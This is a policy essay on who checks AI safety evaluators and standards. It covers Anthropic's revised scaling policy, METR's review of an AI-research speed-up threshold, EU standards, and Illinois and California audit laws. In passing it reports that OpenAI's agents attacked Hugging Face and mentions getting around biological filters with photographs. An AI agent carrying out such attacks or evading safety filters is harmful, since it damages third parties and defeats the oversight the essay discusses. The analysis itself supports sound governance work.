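Inspecting files may work better for AI evaluation than for accounting, because AI evaluators do far fewer jobs. Suppose an evaluator completes 20 evaluations a year and softens the findings of two. An inspector who reads four files at random has a 37% chance of picking at least one of the two, and one who reads ten has a 76% chance. The inspector still has to recognise the problem. If the file from the weapons trial showed that staff never repeated a session with a surprising result, an inspector with no biological training might miss the problem.

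Publishing methods takes little effort and lets any expert look for faults. Readers of the hypothetical trial could see that it had only 40 novices and work out that its uncertainty interval was wide. But evaluators rightly withhold dangerous details, so someone with clearance has to do part of the checking for biological risks.

Removing a licence, a power included in California's recommendations of November 2026, is the harshest penalty on the list and may be the hardest to use. In 2002 a court convicted Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, but by then the firm had collapsed, leaving four large firms that now audit about 80% of the American stock market by value. Regulators therefore have strong reason to avoid losing another. If a country had only two evaluators able to run a biological uplift trial, closing one would give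 the other a monopoly and double its workload. A regulator would need smaller penalties that it could credibly impose, such as making a careless evaluator pay for back-checks on its next five reports.

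## Who answers for whether a standard serves its purpose?

Inspections, back-checks and the threat of losing a licence can deter or catch an evaluator that applies a standard badly, but they don't help when the standard itself is wrong. Suppose the weapons standard still doesn't require tests with photographs, a model passes, and a year later somebody gets its help with a pathogen by uploading photographs of failed experiments. The evaluator can show that it ran every required test. The standard-setter never saw the model, and it wrote what most experts thought sensible at the time. The developer can point to its pass, and the accreditor was right that the evaluator was competent.

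All four may have done their jobs properly, but nobody checked whether models that meet the standard keep such weapons out of reach and, if not, changed the standard. This leaves an accountability gap, in which a standard can fail without anyone having to explain why or losing anything by it. Combining the jobs doesn't close the gap, because the combined body would judge its own standard, as AI developers do now.

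### Anthropic rewrites its own policy

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, promised stricter safeguards as models reached higher capability levels. According to the original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, this implicitly required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind.

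Version 3.0 dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. The policy now separates the safeguards Anthropic will maintain whatever its competitors do, including its existing protections against biological misuse, from a more demanding set it recommends for the whole industry. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, the company still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a model able to transform AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic needs to catch up with them. Otherwise it would "strongly consider" a pause.

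The company's main reason is a collective action problem. If one developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. Its models passed most of the quick biological tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. Governments had acted slowly, and some of the strictest safeguards seemed impossible for one company to achieve alone.

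Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They also point out that the promise was always weaker than it looked, because a footnote in the first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The second version widened this exception to cover a competitor about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. They think it better to be honest about constraints than to keep a commitment that the company wouldn't follow. But they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that some of the 11 other companies with similar frameworks will use it as an excuse to weaken theirs. Mowshowitz,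 in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders believe the company broke its word.

The reasons may well be good, but the people who decided the promise no longer served its purpose were the people it constrained. Anthropic's chief executive and responsible scaling officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who can appoint directors. Once a year an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. The policy limits this review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could report perfect compliance with a policy that had stopped controlling the danger.

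Smaller amendments raise the same difficulty. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) found that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. In May 2025, the month it first applied its security standard for more dangerous models, it reduced the number of insiders, such as dishonest employees, that the standard had to protect against. The company argued that biological misuse would more likely come from a widely shared trick for evading safeguards than from theft by the few employees capable of it. Both explanations are plausible, and evidence from drug and patent reviews somewhat supports the first. But both changes also made the policy easier to satisfy, and nobody outside the company had to approve them.

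### Who decides that a threshold has been crossed?

One of the policy's thresholds is meant to warn when AI is speeding up its own development. Anthropic would meet it if, among other conditions, AI progress ran at twice its earlier pace and automated research plausibly explained much of the speedup. The company reworded the threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

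In August Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, which was the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR reviewed this with access to the unpublished version of the company's report, and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that they hadn't. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, read her colleagues' wider study as showing that progress had crossed it by then. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that study put the speed-up at roughly two, with a plausible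 range from 1.3 to 3. A measurement that uncertain can't reliably show whether progress has crossed a threshold of exactly two.

On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The company had already warned that it might soon meet the threshold, so METR's review may not have caused the statement. The statement appeared in a filing for Anthropic's planned share sale, and Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. Investors can sue over a misleading filing, so Anthropic had a stronger legal reason to be careful there than in a voluntary policy. But investors sue over money they have lost, not over harm to the people the policy exists to protect.

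Outside review helped here because METR could disagree in public, but METR couldn't show readers all the evidence. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the company's redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying that explaining the speed-up would help others go faster.

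Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause, but in November it still delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to strengthen its security and safeguards, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. A company can take more care than its policy requires, but it can also stop taking that extra care without breaking any rule.

The law closes only part of this gap. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Anthropic meets this duty with a separate document, which Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, has criticised as weaker than the main policy and as containing nothing binding about models the company uses internally. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* sets out these criticisms. So the state can hold a company to its framework, but the company has a large say in which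 promises the framework contains.

### Private committees and European law

The EU's AI Act describes in general terms what high-risk systems must achieve, such as managing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, private associations of national standards bodies, to work out the details. Once the Commission publishes a reference to one of their standards in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a "harmonised standard". A company that follows it gains a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities assume it has met the legal duties the standard covers unless they have evidence that it hasn't. Following the standards also lets the makers of some biometric systems assess themselves instead of using a notified body.

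The Commission asked in May 2023 for the standards to be ready by the end of April 2025, but the joint committee missed the deadline. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures, including small drafting groups and permission to skip the final vote on a standard already approved in an earlier vote. The EU has postponed its main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 at the earliest, largely because companies had no standards to follow. Late work by private committees thus helped delay a law passed by elected politicians. The committees had some excuse, since the subject is new, much of the work is voluntary, and European standards commonly take several years to write.

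Anyone can in principle join through a national standards body, but the work takes many days, and large companies can pay staff to do it. In early 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members of the joint committee and found that more than half worked for companies or consultancies, while about a tenth came from civil society. European groups representing consumers and trade unions can take part, but the national bodies have the formal votes. A committee needs people who build AI systems, because others may write requirements that nobody can meet. It is harder to justify leaving developers to decide how much harm is acceptable.

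Suppose a border control system wrongly flags one white traveller in 1,000 and one black traveller in 300. Engineers can measure both rates, but measuring them doesn't settle whether the law should tolerate the difference. If the standards committee sets a maximum ratio between the rates, it has decided a question about discrimination, but if it only requires developers to measure and document the difference, it leaves each developer to decide how large a difference is acceptable.

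The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in 2021 that the Act would hand such choices to bodies with little experience of fundamental rights. The Commission did ask CEN and CENELEC to bring in that expertise, and it can write its own specifications if the standards neglect rights. A member state or the European Parliament can object to a harmonised standard, but the Commission decides how to respond. The Commission is therefore formally responsible, but it might not reject a long-awaited standard after companies had started to build their products around it.

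Standards bodies also sell these standards, which makes it harder for the public to read them and object to them. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosing four harmonised standards, because harmonised standards form part of EU law.

### When a pass protects a company in court

A standard has even more influence if meeting it protects a company from lawsuits. An early version of SB 813, the bill behind California's independent verification organisations, would have offered this protection. Under that 2025 text, the state's attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models, and a developer sued for injury or property damage could have used the certificate as a defence.

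Supporters of this kind of protection argue that developers need a reason to join a voluntary scheme, and that juries are poorly placed to judge whether an AI company was careful. Opponents object that people harmed by a certified model would bear the losses if the standard was weak. Ordinary American negligence law usually treats compliance with a standard as evidence of care, but not as decisive. In 1932 a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable because they lacked working radios that could have warned of a storm, although few tugs carried them. The court could decide that the whole industry's practice was too lax. A complete defence would take that power away from courts and remove one of the few ways to hold anyone responsible for a bad standard.

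An invented example shows how both sides could be right. A certified model has a 1% chance of causing $500 million of harm, and an extra safeguard costing $2 million would cut the chance to 0.4%. If victims can sue, the safeguard is worth buying because it saves the developer $3 million in expected damages. If the certificate blocks every claim, the safeguard saves the developer nothing.

Suppose that developers outside the scheme have a 3% chance of causing the same harm. With the defence, all developers join and each has a 1% risk. Without it, those who join buy the extra safeguard and the rest stay at 3%. The average risk is lower without the defence only if more than about 77% of developers would join anyway. This comparison favours the defence, because it assumes that developers outside the scheme stay careless even though courts could hold them liable.

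By July 2026 the bill instead had a state commission write voluntary standards, and failing to meet one would not by itself make a company liable, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). That analysis describes no defence for companies that pass. The California Chamber of Commerce still objected that seven commissioners couldn't have enough expertise for every use of AI. It also complained that the bill didn't say whether the commission had to follow the state's normal rulemaking procedure, with public comment and court review. Industry groups have their own reasons for wanting that procedure, but it would also help a victims' group that thought a standard too weak.

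### Testing the standard as well as the model

A standard-setter could start by stating the standard's purpose as a claim that evidence could disprove. For the weapons standard, the claim might be that a novice using a model that passes is at most five percentage points more likely to complete the procedure than a novice using the internet. Testing this directly would be expensive. If a fifth of novices succeed without the model, a trial accurate to within five points needs about 490 people in each group. The standard-setter would also need cheaper evidence, such as results from specialists who try to get dangerous help from approved models by any route, including photographs.

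Such a test can also show whether the evaluator or the standard was at fault. A second team could first repeat the standard's tests on 20 models that had passed. If some now fail, the original evaluator probably made errors. If all 20 pass again but five give dangerous help when the specialists try other routes, the fault lies with the standard.

Anthropic set itself the goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding ways round its chemical and biological filters that did at least as well as the outsiders it rewards for finding them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as complete on 6 October 2026, after a comparison with reward programmes run between April and September. The goal was much better than a promise to improve because it had a date and a measure. But Anthropic chose the measure, made the comparison and declared success itself, and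 doing as well as those outsiders or better doesn't mean the filters would stop a determined state.

Fixed review dates would help with standards that nobody gets round to changing. The July text of SB 813 requires the commission to review its standards at least once a year, and allows voluntary pilot schemes to test whether the standards work. A stronger rule would make a standard expire unless the standard-setter published evidence for keeping it. Neither rule would do much about Anthropic's policy, which the company revised five times between February and July 2026. No outsider has to agree that a revision still serves the policy's purpose. Publication alone does some good, since the company used the April revision to respond to readers who had found the wording unclear.

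If something goes wrong, a standard-setter should reconsider the standard before its review date. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a system for reporting harmful events after release, and recommends that governments be able to change the measure a threshold uses as well as its value. A rule could connect the reports to the revisions. For instance, three confirmed cases in a year of approved models giving dangerous help might oblige the standard-setter to reopen the standard within 60 days, and to publish either a change or its reasons for making none.

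For biological weapons, waiting for harm would be disastrous, so the reports would have to cover near misses, such as a user who got part of a procedure past the filters. Developers may not want to report these. Since 1976, aviation has reduced a similar reluctance by letting pilots and others report confidentially to NASA rather than to the regulator that could punish them. Even so, a rise in reports may only mean that people have become more willing to make them.

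### An investigator that can blame the rule-writer

A standard-setter that investigates its own failures has a reason to blame someone else. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, is the best-known attempt to solve this problem. Congress created it in 1967 inside the new Department of Transportation, which also contained the Federal Aviation Administration.

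In June 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario, and the crew landed the plane. The NTSB recommended that the aviation agency require changes to the door's locking system and to the vents in the cabin floor. The agency let the manufacturer deal with the door through voluntary notices to airlines. In March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost the same door near Paris and crashed, killing 346 people.

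Later that year Congress passed the Independent Safety Board Act, and the NTSB left the department in April 1975. Congress reasoned that the board would have to assess other agencies' rules and might need to criticise their officials, and that it could do this properly only if it was "totally separate and independent" from them. Yet the board had given good advice about the DC-10 while it was still inside the department, and the regulator hadn't followed it. Separation protects an investigator's freedom to criticise, but it doesn't ensure that regulators follow the advice.

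The Act also requires the Secretary of Transportation to respond in writing within 90 days to each recommendation the board makes to the department, and to give reasons for refusing any part of it. The board can't write rules or fine anyone, so it has no standard of its own to defend. After the 737 MAX crashes, the board recommended that the aviation agency re-examine the assumptions about pilots' reactions that its certification process had allowed Boeing to make.

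The NTSB has issued more than 15,000 recommendations and says that recipients have adopted over 80% of them. That is a good record for a body that cannot compel anyone to act, but the board calculates this rate itself and counts a minor change to a manual the same as an expensive redesign. Some recommendations have taken decades to carry out. The board began recommending automatic systems to stop trains after a collision in Connecticut in 1969. Congress required them in 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in 2020.

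The United States has no such investigator for AI. The outsiders who investigated the attack on Hugging Face relied on OpenAI to provide its records. A permanent board could demand records by law, but it would still need the developers' expertise, as the NTSB needs the manufacturers'. The NTSB lets companies help establish the facts of an accident but keeps them out of its analysis. The law also bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which probably makes witnesses more open.

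The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is less securely independent than it was. President Trump dismissed its vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, although the law allows board members to be removed only for limited reasons, similar to those that applied to members of the Federal Trade Commission. It is unclear how much of that protection survives the Supreme Court's ruling against Rebecca Slaughter, one of those commissioners, because the NTSB mainly investigates and makes recommendations.

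Legislators could impose a duty to reply without creating a new board. They could require developers to answer, within 90 days, any published finding by an outside reviewer that a safety framework no longer serves its purpose, and they could place the same duty on a state standards commission. In Europe, the Commission could answer for the harmonised standards it has approved. Developers might give reviewers less access to avoid awkward findings, so the duty would work best alongside a legal right of access. Some answers would be evasive, but if the failure happened again, a written refusal would at least show who had decided to leave the standard alone, and why.

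## Which arrangements have been enacted or proposed for frontier AI, and how do they hold up?

In the second half of 2026, American politicians began to settle who should examine the developers of "frontier" AI, the most powerful general-purpose models. Illinois enacted a law on audits in July. California enacted two laws about auditors in September, and six companies signed an accord at the White House later that month. In November a panel of experts proposed much stronger rules for California. All of these arrangements rely mainly on private evaluators, and none lets an evaluator stop a release.

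### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page accord on 29 September. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangers such as cyber attacks and biological threats, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board receive the reports. Trump called this "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the accord creates no new legal duties.

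The outside auditor has to assess whether a company's controls "are operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The company decides what its controls are intended to do, so a biological filter built to block only written requests would pass even if photographs got past it.

The companies also agreed to meet and set standards together, but the accord doesn't name a common auditor or test method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. On 3 December the signatories and the administration agreed that each company would hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors should therefore arrive a month before the standards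 are due. OpenAI already counts its embedded assessments towards the accord, and Anthropic could probably count Accenture's.

The board committee may be the most useful part. Directors can delay a release, and an auditor who reports to them doesn't have to persuade the executives who want to launch. But directors look after the company's interests, and none of the four commitments covers publication, so outsiders might never learn that a committee had ignored its auditor.

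### Illinois audits developers against their own promises

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, is the first American state law to require outside audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026, and the annual audits start on 1 January 2028. They apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) estimates that only a handful of companies meet these thresholds today.

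The bill's text from the Illinois General Assembly requires each of these companies to write, publish and follow its own safety framework. Under the law, the framework must cover topics including security, the company's internal use of its models, and thresholds for catastrophic risk. The auditor reports on whether the company complied and how good its internal controls are. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the auditor must have appropriate expertise and follow generally accepted auditing standards, though few such standards exist for AI.

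Suppose a developer's framework treats any score below 80% on a biology question set as acceptable, and its model scores 71%. The auditor confirms that the developer ran the test and followed its procedure, so the report is favourable. Nobody has asked whether 80% was a sensible limit or whether novices could use the answers. The audit is still useful because it could catch a developer that skipped the test before a hurried release.

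The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result, and the law bars financial interests between the two, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A developer that disliked a report could hire another firm the following year.

Lawyers disagree about whether the state will see full reports. National Law Review says that full reports go to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) interprets the law as giving them the developer's redacted version, with no explicit right to see the rest. If DLA Piper is right, officials couldn't routinely check whether a redaction protected a trade secret or hid an embarrassing finding. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a repeat violation.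 For the smallest company covered, $3 million is about 0.6% of annual revenue.

### What California passed, and what its panel wants

Before California's SB 813 passed, legislators dropped the protection in court for developers of certified models and the planned state commission. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the commission would have written two levels of standards, one for legal compliance and one for emerging best practice.

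The version of SB 813 that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to work out how to select and regulate independent verification organizations, with working groups to advise on standards. Each organization the agency designates must then report every year to the agency and the legislature. The law works alongside AB 1405, which sets up the state's register of AI auditors.

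Neither California law requires a developer to have an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), though an audit may reduce a company's legal liability for harm. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework", but both laws still allow developers to do so. A developer that wants an audit for legal protection has a reason to look for an auditor likely to give it a favorable report.

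Nine days after signing the law, Newsom brought some of its deadlines forward by about a year and asked a panel of experts how to strengthen it. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) lists the ideas the panel was to consider, including verification organizations working permanently inside developers' laboratories.

The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. It proposes that the state set baseline standards and that licensed verifiers turn them into tests. Developers would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could revoke the licence of a verifier that lacked independence or expertise.

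Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that the panel also asked the state to consider assigning evaluations itself, instead of letting developers choose their auditors. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state senate hearing in October that evaluators are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers.

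The report would also let the state order an immediate shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. That power would probably have helped when OpenAI's agents were attacking Hugging Face. It would help much less with biological weapons, because a shutdown can't delete instructions that a novice has already saved or recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. Those dangers require a decision before release, but the governor's summary describes mandatory testing without making release conditional on a pass.

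Another recommendation is a surcharge on the fees that developers pay auditors, to fund CalCompute, a public computing service. With a hypothetical 10% surcharge, a developer would pay an extra $500,000 for a thorough $5 million audit and an extra $100,000 for a quick $1 million audit. The surcharge would therefore be highest for thorough audits, which the state should want. Spending the money on back-checks would at least put it back into auditing.

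These are only recommendations, and legislators could begin introducing bills on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". His promise did not include licensing and assigning verifiers, which would do more to change evaluators' incentives.

Other governments are moving towards licences too. Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend how to license auditors and may consider a bill in early 2027, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the Transparency Coalition, which advised legislators on the Illinois and California bills. DLA Piper describes a discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, under which developers would hire verifiers licensed by the federal government.

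A proposed California ballot initiative would create a commission to certify evaluators, review notices of planned increases in AI capability and, in limited circumstances, delay those increases, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office. The commission would also set criteria, run audits and issue emergency orders, so it would combine nearly all the jobs an AI regulator could have.

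### A clearinghouse, a market or a public laboratory

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit private auditors, collect fees from developers and assign auditors to jobs. The memo argues that recent Supreme Court rulings, including the one against Rebecca Slaughter, have weakened independent federal agencies, so Congress should have the government oversee private auditors instead of doing the technical work itself. The clearinghouse would also be exposed to political pressure, but a president who wanted to soften an evaluation would have to go through the private auditor that the clearinghouse had assigned.

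*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that governments license private regulators for AI. Hadfield and Clark argue that legislators lack the knowledge to write detailed rules, and that leaving the rules to industry makes companies unaccountable to voters. A government would set the outcome it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate, and each developer would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator. The regulators would compete to find the cheapest way to meet the government's target, and those that failed to meet it would lose their licences. Hadfield sat on the California panel, whose licensed verifiers would play a similar role, although the state would write more of the standards itself.

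The plan depends on the government being able to measure the outcome, which is easy for frequent accidents and hard for rare disasters. Suppose the target is one catastrophe per 1,000 model-years (a model-year is one model in use for one year), and 20 models are in use for five years. Even if the true rate is ten times the target, there is a 37% chance that no catastrophe happens. The government would then see a perfect record even though the regulators were failing badly. For biological weapons, it would have to judge regulators by tests and near misses, and would need much of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply.

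*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examined nine auditing regimes in other industries to decide which AI audits a government should run itself. It concluded that this depends on how dangerous the technology is, how sensitive the information is and how expensive it is to verify a company's claims. For advanced AI, it recommended that public bodies participate directly in the safety-critical tests that need access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors under public oversight could examine company governance and security, and run tests that need only ordinary access to a model.

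By one estimate, a jurisdiction as large as the US or the EU might need hundreds of public staff. At an assumed $250,000 each, 200 people would cost $50 million a year, five times the budget of the US government's testing centre. None of the American state schemes assigns the most sensitive tests to a public laboratory, so private firms would run them or nobody would.

### The arrangements side by side

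| Arrangement | Who sets the standard | Who tests | Who pays | Who assigns | Who can stop a release | Who checks the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord (voluntary, September 2026) | The companies | Internal team, then an outside auditor or evaluator | Developer | Developer | Developer | Only the company's board committee |
| Illinois SB 315 (law; audits from 2028) | Developer, on topics set by law | Outside auditor, mostly of compliance | Developer; no fee tied to results | Developer | Developer; the state can seek fines | No licensing body |
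| California SB 813 (law; agency work under way) | State agency, with working groups | Designated verifier, if a company wants one | Client | Client | Developer | State agency, through designation |
| California report (recommendations, November 2026) | State | Licensed verifiers, compulsory | Developer, plus a surcharge | Possibly state officials | Developer; the state could order an emergency shutdown | State, through licences |
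| Clearinghouse (proposal) | Federal body, for auditors | Accredited private auditors | Developers that opt in | Clearinghouse | Not among the four recommendations | Clearinghouse |
| Regulatory markets (proposal) | Government sets outcomes, private regulators the details | Licensed private regulator | Developer | Developer | Depends on the powers that the government grants | Government, through licences |

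### Who pays, and for what?

SB 315, SB 813 and the accord leave developers to choose and pay their evaluators, as polluting plants did in Gujarat before the experiment there. The clearinghouse would change both practices, but its fees are optional. Suppose it costs $60 million a year, split equally among six developers. If three leave, each remaining developer's share rises from $10 million to $20 million, giving them more reason to leave too. The first to leave would probably be those with the most to fear from an auditor they hadn't chosen. A compulsory fee, like the one that funds the body that inspects American financial auditors, would prevent this.

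Assignment by the state also requires several competent evaluators. If only two could run a biological uplift trial and one was excluded for having recently advised the developer, a random draw would have only one candidate. An official who chose the evaluator instead could favour one whose findings suited the governor.

A government can also pay evaluators for finding problems, but the form of the reward matters a lot. *Both Eyes Open* (2023), by Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han, simulates this with AI companies and private regulators in Hadfield and Clark's market. Companies can work safely, cut corners to move faster, or work safely only when their regulator is good at catching corner-cutting. Regulators can invest in thorough monitoring or save the money. More profitable strategies spread because others copy them.

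Bova and colleagues compared two ways for the government to reward regulators. Under "bounty incentives", a regulator earns money only when it catches unsafe behaviour. Under "vigilant incentives", it gets its reward unless the government finds that it missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught.

Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch tends to backfire. As a hypothetical example, suppose the bounty is $5 million and thorough monitoring costs $1 million more per company than lax monitoring. Companies learn to behave well under a thorough regulator, so it catches nobody and loses the extra $1 million. Companies under a lax regulator cut corners, and if it catches one in ten, it earns an average of $0.5 million per company. Regulators who copy whoever earns more therefore become lax, and companies stop behaving safely.

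Under vigilant incentives, the thorough regulator earns $4 million, the reward minus its extra cost. The lax one would earn $0.5 million if the government discovered everything it missed, and $5 million if the government discovered nothing. With these numbers, being thorough is more profitable only if the government discovers more than about 22% of what the lax regulator misses. Repeating one evaluation in five, as Gujarat did, would fall just short of that.

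Bova and colleagues concluded that governments could easily choose rewards that fail, and recommended the vigilant scheme. Their model shows how incentives could work but isn't a forecast, since nobody has measured how real AI companies respond to stricter evaluators. Incentives would be harder to get right if companies could choose their regulator. In the example, if a lax regulator attracted twice as many clients as a thorough one, the government would need to discover about 67% of misses.

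Under SB 315, the auditor gets its fee whatever it finds, as the vigilant scheme requires, but it doesn't automatically lose anything for missing a problem. California's power to revoke licences could provide that penalty, but the state would need someone to look for missed problems, such as a small public laboratory of the kind that Stein and colleagues recommend.

### Access, counts and answering for failure

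Illinois's law handles auditors' access better than their pay. DLA Piper says the law gives auditors access to all necessary materials, within the developer's security and confidentiality rules, so an auditor could insist on records that SecureBio or METR can only ask for. But legal privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers, may limit this access. Cooley warns developers that audit findings may become evidence in lawsuits and advises them to review how privilege applies to audits. A developer could respond by routing more of its internal safety discussions through lawyers, and auditors might not be able to see them.

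None of the accord's four commitments covers access terms. Its milestones are also easy to meet without learning much, since a company that hires an auditor on 31 December has met the date even if the auditor gets only six days. Illinois could end up judging SB 315 in a similar way, because a legislator who asks in 2029 whether it works will find it simplest to count the audits filed and the share that found compliance. It would be better to ask how many material failures the auditors found and what each developer did about them.

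The arrangements differ most in who would answer for a weak standard. In Illinois, a developer can comply with a poor framework, and the auditor can say that it checked what the law required. Under the accord, the companies write the standards together, so each can say that its own were normal for the industry. The California report would make state officials responsible for the baseline, so voters would have someone to blame. Under SB 813, the agency must at least report its working groups' findings to the legislature.

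Public officials may still write a lenient standard, particularly in a state whose economy depends on the companies. The panel's recommendations also cover only catastrophic risk, not automated discrimination or job losses. Its members argue that a system of credentialed auditors will make it easier to test for other harms later.

### Is a test without a veto worse than no test?

Sceptics think that outside evaluation could make matters worse when nobody can act on a bad result. They argue that a developer can use an evaluation to reassure customers and politicians, regardless of what the evaluation was able to show. They also argue that evaluation shifts the burden of proof. Once outsiders have examined a model without finding a danger, anyone who wants to delay it has to prove that one exists, whereas before, people might have asked the developer to prove that none did.

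The accounting scholar Michael Power made a similar argument about audits in *The Audit Society* (1997), describing many as rituals that produce comfort. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of catastrophe from AI, give a technical version in *What AI Evaluations for Preventing Catastrophic Risks Can and Cannot Do*. They argue that evaluations can show that a model has at least a certain ability but can't establish the most it could do. If that is right, tests alone can't support the reassurance people draw from them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) supports outside assessment but calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to.

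How much harm reassurance does depends on the quality of the test. In the earlier example, where one untested model in ten is dangerous, a test that 90% of the dangerous models pass barely lowers the risk. A pass then increases expected harm if it leads people to increase their reliance on the model by more than about 10%. If only half of the dangerous models pass, reliance would have to rise by more than about 90% to have that effect. The sceptics therefore have a strong case against hurried or narrow tests, but a much weaker one against good tests.

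Supporters of evaluation reply that a report can have consequences even if the evaluator has no veto. Customers can refuse to buy, insurers can charge more, and courts can use the findings. In the week of the panel's report, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyber attacks by its agents, and a record of ignored warnings would matter in a case like that. These consequences follow only where the evaluator reports honestly and somebody outside the company can read the report, so this argument supports the Illinois law more than the accord.

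They also argue that voluntary testing builds the methods and staff that a binding law would need. The accord states that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Sceptics expect a voluntary scheme to satisfy demand for a law instead. In a spring 2026 survey cited by Jefferson Public Radio, about three in four Californians said the government should require testing of advanced models, and a politician could point to the accord as an answer. The record so far is mixed. California's panel proposed compulsory testing seven weeks after the accord, while the administration in Washington has kept to self-policing.

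A law can also put the burden of proof back on the developer. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers present a structured argument that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and that evaluators and regulators then look for flaws in it. Under this approach, a failed or unfinished test would count against the developer. But it requires a regulator that can reject the argument, and the sceptics say there isn't one.

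Giving evaluators the veto would create other problems. Developers would lobby them harder and share less with them, and a small nonprofit might hesitate to block a product worth billions of dollars. It makes more sense for evaluators to report their findings and for a public authority to decide, as with many ordinary products. Of the arrangements in the table, only the California report comes close to this, and its power to order a shutdown would apply after a company had refused to contain a dangerous system. The proposed ballot initiative would let a commission act earlier by delaying an increase in capability.
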